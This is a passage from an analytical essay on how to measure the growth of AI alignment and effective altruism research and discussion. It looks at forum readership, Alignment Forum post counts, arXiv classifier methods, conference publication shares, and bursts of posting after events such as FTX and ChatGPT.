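Despite these faults, the operators' figures cover the great majority of users, who are missing from counts of posts and comments. If LessWrong's weekly commenters had stayed at 400 while its other visitors doubled from 44,000 to 88,000, the public record would have shown no change.

Some of these silent readers go on to work in the field. Training for Good, which ran a fellowship in European technology policy, had more than 100 applicants. Twelve of them came through the EA Forum, and six of those 12 got one of the 17 places. The announcement that reached them adds only one to a count of posts.

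Old posts keep finding readers too. One donor to Lightcone described watching David Bau, a professor who studies the inner workings of neural networks, introduce students to the subject with a LessWrong post about the "logit lens", a technique for looking at a language model's predictions as they form. A chart of new posts shows such a piece only in the month its author published it, while page views record its use for as long as people return to it. (A whole class looking at the professor's screen would still register as one visitor.)

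Nobody knows how many people read the forums without posting. Cheng estimated the EA Forum's yearly total at 20,000 to 30,000 people by roughly doubling its 13,700 logged-in users, because about half of its traffic came from visitors who weren't logged in. If logged-out visitors view fewer pages each than logged-in users, they make up more than half of the people, and on LessWrong they outnumber logged-in users by ten to one. However, some of them are regular users on a second device, so they may be counted twice. The LessWrong developer who defended the Forum's costs was surprised that logged-in users made up so much of its traffic, since their share on LessWrong was 10 to 20%. The Forum's published page views also looked 20 to 30% too low compared with the Google Analytics data, and the developer suspected that CEA was filtering out some visits.

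The value of an hour of reading is also hard to estimate. In June 2025 a commenter divided the EA Forum's daily running cost by its 240 hours of daily use and got $6.17 an hour. The commenter suspected that people would use the site much less if they had to pay that much, and concluded that CEA should spend less on it. Another user put the value of their own reading at $400 an hour. This user assumed a career that does at least $10 million worth of good over 40 years, which makes four years worth at least $1 million, then credited the Forum with a fifth of that, or $200,000, for about 500 hours of reading. The user acknowledged large error bars, and few readers would claim a career like that, but the estimate shows how a small number of hours could matter a great deal.

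Many of the other hours people spend on the EA Forum are closer to leisure. In CEA's 2023 survey, many respondents treated the Forum as entertainment, often in place of Twitter or other casual reading. In the 2024 survey, most said that little or none of their time there would otherwise have gone to work. Use of the site still rises during working hours, which Cheng interpreted to mean that people visit the Forum when they would otherwise be taking a break somewhere else online.

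## Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers as counts of research

Reading time is a poor guide to how much research a site's users produce. Counting what researchers write is more direct. The two main places where alignment researchers can make work public quickly are the Alignment Forum and arXiv, a free online archive where scientists upload papers, usually before a journal or conference has reviewed them.

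### Kirchner and colleagues' count

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, books, newsletter summaries, interview transcripts and wiki entries. As a baseline, they added about 28,000 LessWrong posts, 1,679 arXiv papers on neighbouring topics and 1,000 on quantum physics. Their growth analysis uses only the Alignment Forum and arXiv, which they considered the two largest sources that didn't duplicate each other.

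Output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. A twentyfold rise over five years means growth of about 80% a year. (The team downloaded the forum posts on 21 March 2022, so its data for that year cover less than three months.)

The team then sorted the articles by subject without choosing the subjects in advance. A language model called SPECTER turned each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, known as an embedding, so that texts about similar things got similar numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. A standard algorithm, k-means, divided the embeddings into five groups. It starts with five central points, assigns every article to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its articles, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The team named the groups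 afterwards, mainly by looking at who had written the most articles in each.

| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Mostly published on | Articles by the five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | AI systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv | 163 (29%) |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Alignment Forum | 444 (45%) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv | 75 (13%) |
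| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Alignment Forum | 70 (18%) |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and building it in | 670 | Alignment Forum | 165 (25%) |

The last column adds up the authors' individual totals, so it counts an article twice if two of them wrote it. The clusters contain 3,201 articles, 356 more than the 2,845 posts and papers in the main collection, so this breakdown must cover a larger set.

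Theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. Some of this division may reflect style, because a formal abstract and a chatty blog opening would probably get different embeddings even if they were about the same problem. The team also acknowledged that its choice of five clusters was partly subjective. But the names in each cluster support the division. Academics who work on robots and learning agents, such as Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, lead the first cluster, while regular forum writers such as Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski are among the leaders of the second.

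The two counts therefore measure different kinds of work. If the field moved from theory to experiments, the number of forum posts could level off while the field kept growing.

### The apparent fall after 2019

Kirchner and colleagues' first count of arXiv papers fell steeply after 2019, while their count of Alignment Forum posts kept rising. They suspected a problem with their data rather than a move by researchers from papers to forum posts.

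They started from a bibliography that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled in 2020, and added later papers from two other reading lists, mentions in a newsletter and whatever they found themselves. Riedel and Deibel had searched more systematically, so the number of papers collected per year would have fallen after 2020 even if researchers had kept writing at the same rate.

To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier that scores how much each paper resembles alignment research. The positive examples were the 707 papers already in the collection, and the negative examples were the 1,679 papers that those papers cited but that weren't in the collection. The team trained it on 80% of these examples and tested it on the other 20%.

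The classifier achieved an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper has a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen paper of the other kind. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1.

The team then downloaded every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section, cs.AI, and kept those that scored above 75%. (This cut-off is unrelated to the AUC of 0.75.) That added 4,621 papers. With these included, the fall disappeared, and arXiv papers on alignment appeared to have increased as fast as forum posts.

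### How good the correction was

An AUC of 0.75 is modest for this task, because alignment papers made up 30% of the examples but surely a much smaller share of cs.AI. To use invented figures, suppose a classifier accepts 40% of alignment papers and 10% of the rest. Among the 2,386 examples, it would accept about 283 alignment papers and 168 others, so 63% of the papers it accepted would be about alignment. Among 40,000 papers, 1,000 of them about alignment, it would accept 400 alignment papers and 3,900 others, so the share would be only 9%.

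The real classifier probably did better than that. It was tested on hard negative examples, all of which alignment researchers had cited, whereas most papers in cs.AI scored close to 0%. Some of the negative examples may also have been alignment papers that the collection had missed, and the test would have counted accepting them as an error. Still, the classifier found six and a half times as many papers in one section of arXiv as the team had collected by hand from the whole archive. Either the hand collection had missed most of the field or the classifier had let in a lot of ordinary AI research, and some of each seems likely.

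The team also confirmed that the classifier rejected papers on quantum physics, but this is an easy test. It is harder to distinguish a paper on making a robot safe from one on making it competent.

The 75% cut-off is a weakness because Kirchner and colleagues chose it partly by looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored. They therefore selected arXiv papers that resembled forum posts and then compared the growth of the two. Neither the scores nor the cut-off used dates, so the selection can't have directly created a rising curve. But most of the forum's posts were recent, so a cut-off based partly on their scores may favour papers with recent vocabulary.

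Finally, computer science as a whole was also growing. *Reproducibility* (2025) gives 475,933 publications in information and computer science for 2019 and 639,524 for 2022, a 34% increase. If the classifier wrongly accepted a fixed share of papers, the number of mistakes would have grown with the field. That growth is too small to explain the whole rise in alignment papers, though AI was probably growing faster than computer science in general. The share of each year's cs.AI papers that passed the cut-off would be a better measure, but the team charted only the number.

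The fall in the number of papers after 2019 was almost certainly an artefact of how the team collected them, since it began just where the inherited bibliography ended. The evidence that papers then grew as fast as posts is much weaker.

### Posts older than the forum

Some posts on the Alignment Forum are older than the forum itself. Some came from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which had itself opened with several months of earlier work, according to *New forum for MIRI research* (2015). *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* mentions that for the closed test in July 2018, the developers also copied over some LessWrong posts that seemed suitable. Members can also promote a LessWrong post long after its author wrote it. A 2016 post promoted in 2021 would add to the count for 2016, so the figure for a past year can keep rising.

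Even the operators' own total probably includes imported older posts. In August 2021, *Welcome & FAQ!* reported that researchers had published about 2,000 posts since the 2018 launch. Seven months later, Kirchner and colleagues found only 2,138 posts of any date. At more than 400 posts a year, at least 230 of those should have appeared after August, which leaves about 1,900 from all earlier years, fewer than the operators reported for the period since the launch alone.

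A growth curve that left out these older posts would start from zero in 2018, making the site's launch look like the start of the field. But the posts are only a small selection of what people wrote in the early years, because the older forum's scope was narrow and the developers copied only some of the relevant LessWrong posts. From 2018 on, by contrast, the site took in alignment work of every school.

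Suppose LessWrong users wrote 100 posts about alignment in 2016 and 100 in 2020, and 15 of the earlier posts and 60 of the later ones ended up on the Alignment Forum. A chart of the forum would show a fourfold increase, although users had written the same number of posts. A similar difference in coverage probably exaggerates the rise from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017. A comparison that starts in 2019, the forum's first full year, would avoid most of this exaggeration.

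### Whether a post is a unit of research

A count of Alignment Forum posts gives new research, informal discussion and summaries equal weight. The forum has never asked its members for finished papers. The operators' rule of thumb in *Welcome & FAQ!* is that a thought belongs there if you would mention it to a colleague in your lab or to someone at a research workshop. They also asked 34 early users how often they wanted to read different kinds of content, on a scale where 4 meant once every week or two. New theoretical research scored 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, informal discussion of methods and assumptions 4.1, and summaries of existing research 3.7.

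A paper can take much more work than a post. Issa Rice estimated that writing a forum post on the arguments for one kind of theoretical research took less than 20 hours, not counting the earlier reading and thinking. Turning the post into an arXiv paper took Rice another 89 hours and co-author David Manheim 20 to 60. Manheim thought the added material and citations improved the work, but the more scholarly style and the struggle with margins and diagrams did not. So the paper took at least six times as long to write as the post but didn't contain six times as much research.

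Forum posts and papers are also reviewed differently. The forum's operators describe its votes as a kind of "peer review", and the quotation marks are theirs. By their figures, the forum had about 9,000 comments on 2,000 posts in 2021, or four or five per post. A good comment can be as useful as a referee's report, but nobody has to write one, and people can vote on a post without reading all of it.

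Kirchner and colleagues found that forum posts usually had one author or a team of fewer than five, whereas some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. One reason is that the forum's software didn't let every user add co-authors until 2019, and many people may not have known about the feature even in 2022. Some older posts listed under one author may therefore be joint work. The researchers also suggested that big collaborations are too slow for a forum built for speed, and that some arXiv papers list people who did little of the work.

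A few writers account for a large part of the total, as on the EA Forum. Stuart Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, with 239 articles, about one in 13. In alignment foundations, the top five authors wrote up to 45% of the articles. If they had spent a year writing one long book instead, the forum's count of theory articles could have fallen by nearly half without any loss of research. The tool alignment cluster, mostly on arXiv, depended far less on its leading authors.

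Authors also use posts to announce papers. Kirchner's team announced its paper in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a LessWrong post whose summary closely follows the paper's abstract. Adding posts to papers counts a project like this twice. The team defended its choice of sources by arguing that the Alignment Forum would contain most blog posts and reports because people repost or announce them there. This is a fair argument that the data left little out, but the same practice means that the data contain duplicates.

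The opposite error happens when an author spreads one work over many posts. *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, first appeared as a series of more than a dozen forum posts, which Byrnes later combined into a single PDF. A count of forum posts therefore includes this one work more than a dozen times.

### Reasons to publish on the forum or on arXiv

In 2020, counts of formal publications missed much of the field. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) reported a significant increase in research since 2015, based on a search of three academic databases. The researchers warned that a considerable amount of interesting work never reached peer-reviewed outlets. Some of that work appeared only as preprints, and some only in blogs and their comments, where other researchers could easily overlook and repeat it. MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research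 at all, for security reasons.

Two years later, alignment researchers debated on their own forums whether more posts should go on arXiv. Supporters pointed out that arXiv papers show up in Google Scholar, collect citations and reach people outside the alignment community. Manheim gave the example of a paper on Goodhart's law that grew out of a forum post and had nearly 60 citations. A former research consultant reported that summaries for government and industry almost always left out anything that academic search engines didn't index.

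Others thought posting to arXiv wasn't worth the trouble. A web page is easier to search and read than a PDF, and people looking for AI safety topics would probably find the forum first. Some authors also want fewer readers, because they worry that their ideas could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, wanted more of the best work on arXiv but suggested that a blog post that took less than 300 hours should probably stay off it. He also advised against putting technical work only in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence section, since much of it belongs in the sections for machine learning, computer vision or language. Kirchner and colleagues' classifier searched only cs.AI, so it would have missed papers listed only in those other sections.

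arXiv also turns some work away. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, submitted a well-regarded analysis of how a small network learns arithmetic. arXiv rejected it as a printout of the blog post, and then again after Nanda had it properly typeset. arXiv also rejected Byrnes's PDF, which then went to another archive. A count of arXiv papers would leave out both, though few people in the field would deny that they are research.

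The date a work appears on arXiv can be misleading. Joe Carlsmith's widely read report on the risk from power-seeking AI appeared there more than a year after he first published it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive still hadn't appeared there by August 2022. When researchers move existing posts to arXiv, the number of papers rises without any new research, and some of those papers are counted in a later year than the one in which they were first published.

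### Where alignment work appears now

Conferences have since become a major outlet. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the AI and AI ethics conferences it covers accepted 34 AI safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The number of safety papers grew much faster than the conferences themselves, most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it rose from 160 to 580. These figures are better evidence of growth than Kirchner and colleagues' arXiv curve because the share allows for the expansion of AI research in general. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that one leading conference, ICLR, grew about nineteenfold between 2017 and 2025.

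In 2020 these conferences accepted only a few dozen safety papers, while the Alignment Forum was receiving several hundred posts a year, so a count of conference papers would have missed most of the field's public work. By 2025 a count of forum posts alone would miss well over a thousand conference papers, unless their authors also announced them there.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly survey by the research group Arb, puts papers and blog posts in one list and sorts them by research agenda. The compilers went through all the year's Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong's AI posts, arXiv papers that mention alignment or safety, and the work of about 120 researchers. They also checked several people's lists of links and a year of Twitter, because much work appears on companies' own websites. Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its research on the inner workings of models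 on its own site. The review lists 21 outputs under Anthropic, 14 under Google DeepMind and 13 under OpenAI.

Arb's theory sections list 65 outputs, compared with 202 on the internal workings of models and 183 on evaluations, which test what models can do or are inclined to do. Theory makes up about 8% of roughly 800 links, whereas alignment foundations alone made up 31% of Kirchner and colleagues' articles in 2022. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Arb selects notable work and Kirchner's team counted every post. But such a large difference probably reflects a real shift towards experiments, which have tended to appear on arXiv. The forum's share of the field's output has therefore probably fallen, even if it publishes as many posts as before.

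The review's size is a poor measure of growth. The compilers had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and explain in *Methodology* that they "looked harder and the field has grown". They put the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so about 440 of the 500 additional links came from looking harder. The list also has some mistakes. AE Studio, a research group, complained that the links to its three outputs were correct but the titles appeared to be made up, probably by a language model the compilers had used.

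Conferences still publish little of some kinds of safety research. Control research, for example, looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. By one automated count, three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted only about nine papers mainly on AI control between 2019 and mid-2026. Arb lists 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone. Theory is also underrepresented. In *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel (who helped compile the 2020 bibliography) announced that the new alignment journal would take work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. They plan to pay reviewers and hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission. If the journal succeeds, some theory that would once have appeared only on the forum will appear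 in the journal too.

Academics treat some forum posts as part of the literature. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a paper on the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, cites a 2022 Alignment Forum post on types of misalignment in the same list as papers and books.

Paper counts aren't a precise measure of research either. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of close to 4,000 papers that Claude found and read for Corm, an EA Forum user. Corm thinks that most of them aren't substantive and that their authors mainly wanted publications for their academic careers. This is a newcomer's impression, but formal publication does have incentives of its own. Counts also depend on what "alignment" is taken to mean. It can mean adjusting a chatbot to its users' preferences, a topic with more than 200 papers a year by 2025 according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge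 Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). Some people would count all of those papers as safety research, and others hardly any. Arb's search for "alignment" also returned papers on matching sequences, which are unrelated to AI safety.

### Breaks in arXiv's own growth

The growth rate of arXiv submissions has changed twice since 2022, which makes arXiv harder to use as a standard of comparison. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, modelled monthly submissions from 2010 onwards as steady percentage growth, adjusted for the season, the number of weekdays and the pandemic. Contaldi then tested a change of growth rate at every possible month and kept the two that improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity, one in mid-2022 and one between December 2025 and February 2026.

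| arXiv papers | Growth per year, January 2022 to November 2025 | Level compared with that trend, December 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside computer science | 8% | +17% |
| Mathematics (outside computer science) | 7% | +27% |
| Computer science | 24% | +6% |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 47% | −5% |

The first break in the growth trend came from computer science, especially AI. Other fields kept growing at about their usual rate. The date of the break is uncertain because submissions were also recovering from a slump after the pandemic.

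Using the same classifier to update Kirchner and colleagues' arXiv curve could exaggerate the growth of alignment research. Growing at 47% a year, cs.AI more than quadrupled between January 2022 and November 2025. If the classifier wrongly accepted a constant share of these papers, the number of mistakes would also have more than quadrupled, and alignment research would appear to have grown rapidly even if it had not grown at all.

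The second break followed the release of AI models that can work on long tasks with little supervision. It was strongest in mathematics, where submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two thirds of this growth came from an increase in the number of authors. Single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Contaldi's analysis uses only dates, categories and author lists, so it can't show which papers involved AI, but Contaldi knows of no other explanation that fits the pattern. Contaldi concludes that publication counts in the affected fields are no longer comparable with those from before late 2025.

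cs.AI shows no such break, so experimental alignment papers may be less affected. However, cs.AI was already growing so fast that a wave of AI-written papers could have replaced some of the growth that would otherwise have come from people. Alignment theory looks more exposed. The surge was largest in fields where a researcher needs only a desk, and theoretical alignment work, often by one author and close to mathematics, fits that description well.

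The extra work needed to produce a paper rather than a post has also shrunk. Rice and Manheim spent more than 100 hours turning one post into a paper. An AI model gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft for Contaldi's own paper, which went from the first question to a complete draft in less than four hours.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv responded to the surge by limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Submissions didn't visibly fall in the first three weeks. But rejected papers count towards the limit, so an author who submits a borderline forum post to arXiv now risks using one of the month's two submissions on a rejection, and may decide to leave the post on the forum.

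## Bursts of posting after events

arXiv's totals jumped because people found faster ways to write papers. On the forums, the sharpest jumps have usually followed something in the news or a widely read piece of writing. Some left a site busier for years, while others faded within months. In the first month of a burst, the two look the same on a chart.

### AI posts on LessWrong in 2022

LessWrong has six core tags: Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Community and Practical. In 2021, none covered more than 30% of posts. In April 2022, the number of AI posts rose sharply, while the number on other topics changed little. Later that year, the site's team found that the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

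The other topics held steady, so AI's share grew because people wrote more about AI. On the EA Forum in 2023, by contrast, AI safety took a larger share of a shrinking total. A rise in share can also understate the growth in writing about AI. Suppose a site has 100 posts a month, 30 of them about AI. If AI posts double and nothing else changes, their share rises only from 30% to 46% (60 of 130). For their share to double to 60%, AI posts would have to rise to 105, three and a half times the original number.

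The team's chart covered all posts with at least 0 karma. AI's share was even higher with a higher threshold, so the surge can't have been mainly posts that readers disliked. The upvoted posts weren't necessarily research, though, because frightened readers can also upvote posts that express fear.

The other topics held steady partly because the team intervened. It worried that AI was crowding out the site's original subject, so it asked the writer Duncan Sabien to publish a rationality handbook as a series of posts over a month. Without these posts, the line for rationality might have dipped.

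Some users asked why the team didn't just move AI posts to the Alignment Forum. The team replied that the Alignment Forum was meant for a selection of especially good work. A count of Alignment Forum posts would therefore have included only the posts from the surge that members chose to promote. Kirchner and colleagues' growth curve includes none of the surge, because they downloaded the forum posts on 21 March 2022, less than two weeks before it began.

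### Causes that arrived together

The LessWrong team offered several explanations, based on impressions rather than measurement. In April, Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, in which he treated humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI as very poor. A little later he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave many reasons to expect disaster. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out within days of the first essay. The team thought the essays and models had together persuaded many people that the danger was real, and that these people were writing to work out what they thought.

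The team also pointed to new training programmes, such as SERI MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and Refine, which supported people with unusual approaches to alignment. Their participants were starting to work on AI safety full time and to publish on LessWrong.

The first essay, the two models and the training programmes could all have raised the monthly count for April 2022. To estimate their separate effects, an analyst would need some months with a new essay but no new model, and others with a new model but no new essay. The effects may not be separable even in principle. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the essay alone would have prompted 20 extra posts and the models alone 20, but that together they prompted 70 because each made the other more convincing. There would then be no single correct answer to how many posts the essay caused.

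Daily records can narrow down the possible explanations for a burst. GreaterWrong's archive lists the time, author, karma and number of comments for each LessWrong post. On 2 April 2023, four days after *TIME* magazine published an article by Yudkowsky calling for a halt to AI development, the archive lists eight posts in about five hours. Four were about AI, including *GTP4 capable of limited recursive improving?* (Kashirin, 2023) and *Scared about the future of AI*. These four had a total of 15 karma and 21 comments. An essay by Sabien on another subject, posted the same evening, had 90 karma and 96 comments.

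A monthly total counts all eight posts equally, while the listing shows that half of them were about AI and that most of those drew little interest. *Scared about the future of AI* is the plainest example of a reaction to the news, but it had a score of −1, so the rule the team used for its 2022 chart would have excluded it. One evening is far too little to describe the whole month, but a program could sort every post from a burst in the same way.

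An analyst could also count the new AI posts that link to either of Yudkowsky's essays, mention PaLM or DALL-E 2, or acknowledge a training programme. People who respond to an essay usually link to it, and trainees often name the programme that supported their work. But the categories would overlap, and authors may link to something they had read that didn't prompt the post. For example, someone alarmed by DALL-E 2 could well have cited Yudkowsky.

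Account ages would help separate regulars who switched to AI from newcomers. If regulars had mostly switched, their posts on other topics should have fallen. Total posts on those topics held steady, which suggests that many of the extra AI posts came from newcomers or from regulars writing more than before, though the commissioned series weakens this inference.

Keyword searches can also show when interest in a subject rose more precisely than broad tags can. Brooks adapted an interactive tool that charts how often words appear on the EA Forum, and summarized the discussion for each month of 2025. An analyst could use such a tool to check whether a term spread before or after the event that supposedly made it popular.

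JWS found that the share of EA Forum posts tagged "AI safety" had already begun to climb around autumn 2021, which is a reason to doubt that the growth began in April 2022. JWS asked readers whether any AI event could explain the earlier rise. The chart averaged the data over six months, which blurs dates, but even if each average were centred on its month, a jump in April would appear to start no earlier than January. Part of the later rise came from relabelling. The tag "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022 and was then largely replaced by "AI safety", so a chart of either tag alone would misstate how much people wrote about the subject.

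### The EA Forum's two peaks

In JWS's record, the EA Forum's monthly numbers of posts and words peaked in August 2022, while comments, votes and the total karma on posts peaked in November.

JWS linked the August peak to the release that month of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill on the moral importance of the long-term future. The audience also grew around that time, with over 50% more monthly users in September 2022 than in March. By October, monthly users were 143% higher than a year earlier. Based on the 1,954 that CEA had reported for October 2021, that would be about 4,750.

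Another possible cause is a contest for criticism of effective altruism that ran that summer. An analysis of the movement's public data a year later attributed most of the August peak in posts with at least two upvotes to the contest. The number of these posts had already jumped in July, before the book came out, which favours the contest as the explanation. If the contest was the main cause, people wrote some of the August posts in the hope of winning a prize.

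The November peak has a clearer cause. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and CEA described a sudden tenfold increase in engagement. Its moderators' workload grew even more, because the discussions were unusually heated and attracted spam and trolls. One user worried that the site would focus too much on the scandal and opened a thread for thoughts about FTX that didn't merit their own post. A thread like this turns some potential posts into comments, which may be one reason comments peaked that month and posts didn't.

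The two peaks differ mainly because reacting to a post is easier than writing one. A user can vote in a second and comment in a few minutes, so votes and comments rise almost at once after a shock, and many people can argue under the same few posts. A long post takes days or weeks, so post counts depend more on contests, planned launches and work already under way. Comments on the EA Forum peaked in the month of a fraud scandal, while posts peaked in the month of a book launch and a contest, and neither peak was mainly about AI safety.

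The fallout produced a second burst early in 2023, after an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom came to light and *TIME* reported on sexual misconduct in the movement. A reader of CEA's dashboard figures was surprised by how much of the year's engagement had gone to posts about the community. CEA replied that a few extreme events had largely determined the average, so it didn't reflect a typical week.

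The share of first-time authors stayed at about a third throughout. But JWS's first study counted only people who wrote posts, and newcomers drawn in by the FTX scandal were probably more likely to comment than to post.

### What remained after FTX

Visits to effectivealtruism.org, the movement's main website, show that attention can rise while interest in joining falls. From 2017 to July 2022, its homepage received roughly 10,000 to 20,000 views a month. Monthly views rose to about 50,000 in October, during the publicity for the book, and almost doubled in November. But views of the site's introduction to effective altruism fell after the collapse to their lowest level since the record began in 2017.

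Many of the new visitors to the homepage evidently wanted to read about a scandal, and few wanted to learn about the movement. Traffic to the introductory page is an imperfect test of this, because it was already lower in June 2022 than in February, and a technical fault made the figures for the months between unreliable. The decline may therefore have started before FTX failed, and the book may have interrupted it for a while.

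Google searches for "effective altruism" faded much as the burst of posting on the EA Forum did. They jumped when FTX failed, and by March 2023 had returned to about their level in the first half of 2022. By the following summer, several of the most common related searches were hostile, such as "effective altruism cult".

Other losses were more lasting. The movement's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost an average of 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. The rate of new pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, fell by about 70%. The spike in comments therefore came as the movement was starting to decline, and use of the EA Forum declined too.

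People disagree about how much of this decline FTX caused. A commenter pointed out that many effective altruism organisations, including CEA, had paused or cut back outreach after the collapse, which could have reduced participation even if nobody had been put off. The analyst agreed that this might explain the newsletter's losses but found it less convincing for the EA Forum, whose users already knew about the movement. Lost funding and disillusionment with the movement's leaders were other possible causes. All of these causes are linked to FTX in some way, but they have different implications for whether people would return.

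### Separating a reaction from lasting growth

To measure an event's lasting effect on posting, an analyst needs to know how active the site was before the event and the level at which activity settled afterwards. For example, a hypothetical site might normally have 100 posts a month, then 180, 150 and 120 in the three months after an event, and then a steady 110.

| Month after the event | Posts | Above the old level | Lasting part | Passing part |
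|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Second | 150 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Third | 120 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 560 | 160 | 40 | 120 |

The event produced 160 extra posts in four months but a lasting rise of only 10%. An analyst who stopped after the first month would report growth of 80%, and one who compared the four months with the four before would report 40%. Analysts can measure the lasting rise only after the count has stopped falling.

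The lasting gain is easier to measure when posting was steady before the event. If the site had already been growing by 2% a month, it would have reached about 108 posts by the fourth month without any event, and the lasting gain would be about 2%. A month later, the old trend would have passed 110. If the count stayed at 110, an analyst would have to conclude that growth had slowed after the event, even though the site was busier than before.

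The EA Forum had almost exactly as many monthly users in August 2023 as in August 2022, so comparing the two months shows no effect from FTX. But the number had more than doubled in the year to October 2022, and compared with that trend, the loss of users looks very large. The true loss is probably smaller, because the book had inflated the 2022 figures and growth could hardly have continued at that pace for long.

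Comparing the same month in different years also removes regular seasonal changes. A CEA developer commented on JWS's study, *EA EDA looking at forum trends across 2023*, that activity often dips around the winter holidays and suggested adjusting for it. Without that adjustment, a burst in November may seem to fade faster than it did because December is quiet.

Smoothing creates a different error by making a short burst of activity look like a long one. If users write 210 extra comments on a single day, a 21-day average like JWS's will be 10 comments a day higher for three weeks. Daily figures are better for dating a reaction, and smoothed ones are better for finding the level at which activity settles.

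The analyst can then look at who wrote the extra posts. In the example above, the lasting 10 posts a month could come from five newcomers who each write two, or from regulars who now post slightly more often. Only the first case adds people to the site. Grouping authors by the month of their first post would distinguish the two, provided the analyst compares the share who keep writing with the usual share. If 5% of newcomers normally keep writing and 5% of those who arrive in a burst do too, the burst has brought in more people of the usual kind. A lower rate would suggest that more of the newcomers were only briefly curious.

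### ChatGPT, boardroom drama and AI 2027

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. The FTX scandal was still drawing many comments on the EA Forum, so a monthly chart of activity there can't cleanly measure the response to ChatGPT. LessWrong activity is a better measure, since the site's operators thought FTX had affected it much less.

In spring 2023, LessWrong's traffic was twice what it had been a year earlier, according to *LW team is adjusting moderation policy*. The team thought the many new users came more to discuss AI than because they shared the site's standards of argument. The team had noticed this shift for a few years but said it had become much more extreme in the previous few months. The AI surge was already beginning around spring 2022, so the comparison may understate the change since 2021.

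The team couldn't tell whether the higher traffic would last. It noted beside its chart that the *Times* didn't link to LessWrong every week, but might from then on. In late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* reported that many measures had peaked in 2023 and that the spike was over. It attributed the peak mainly to ChatGPT, *AGI Ruin* and Yudkowsky's *TIME* article.

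Of these, *AGI Ruin* fits the timing worst. It appeared in 2022, so it might have raised the level from which the 2023 spike began, but it doesn't explain why 2023 was busier. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause fit better. JWS attributed the rise of AI safety on the EA Forum in March 2023 to them.

In 2024, after the spike, most measures of activity on LessWrong were still around four to five times their 2017 level and twice the peak of the old site. Much of that growth came before ChatGPT, so it reflects the rebuilt site's overall growth and gives little idea of what the 2023 burst added. The apparent end of the burst turned out to be a pause, as 2025 became the site's busiest year yet.

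Comments on the EA Forum rose less after AI events than after arguments within the effective altruism movement. They rose in September and October 2023, after a dispute about how Nonlinear, a small organisation in the movement, had treated its employees, and again in December, when Nonlinear published its defence. JWS couldn't find a clear cause for several spikes over the summer, and attributed a spring increase in posts to April Fools' Day.

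JWS's account doesn't mention a spike from the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Some of the board members who removed him had ties to effective altruism, so a reaction on the EA Forum would have been natural. But JWS wasn't testing for one, and a 21-day average could easily hide five days of argument between two disputes about Nonlinear. JWS proposed finding the sharpest changes in the series first, then looking for events to match them. This would be a fairer test than starting with an event, because an analyst with a cause already in mind can usually find a bump near it.

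AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, reached far more people than most forum posts do. Lightcone Infrastructure says that people have viewed it more than 9 million times, and estimates that articles, videos and social media posts about it reached around 100 million people. Lightcone also says it prompted a good deal of discussion on LessWrong about when powerful AI will arrive, but gives no count of those posts. We can't infer the number from the year's totals, because submissions to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025 and much of the new material broke the site's rules on AI-written text.

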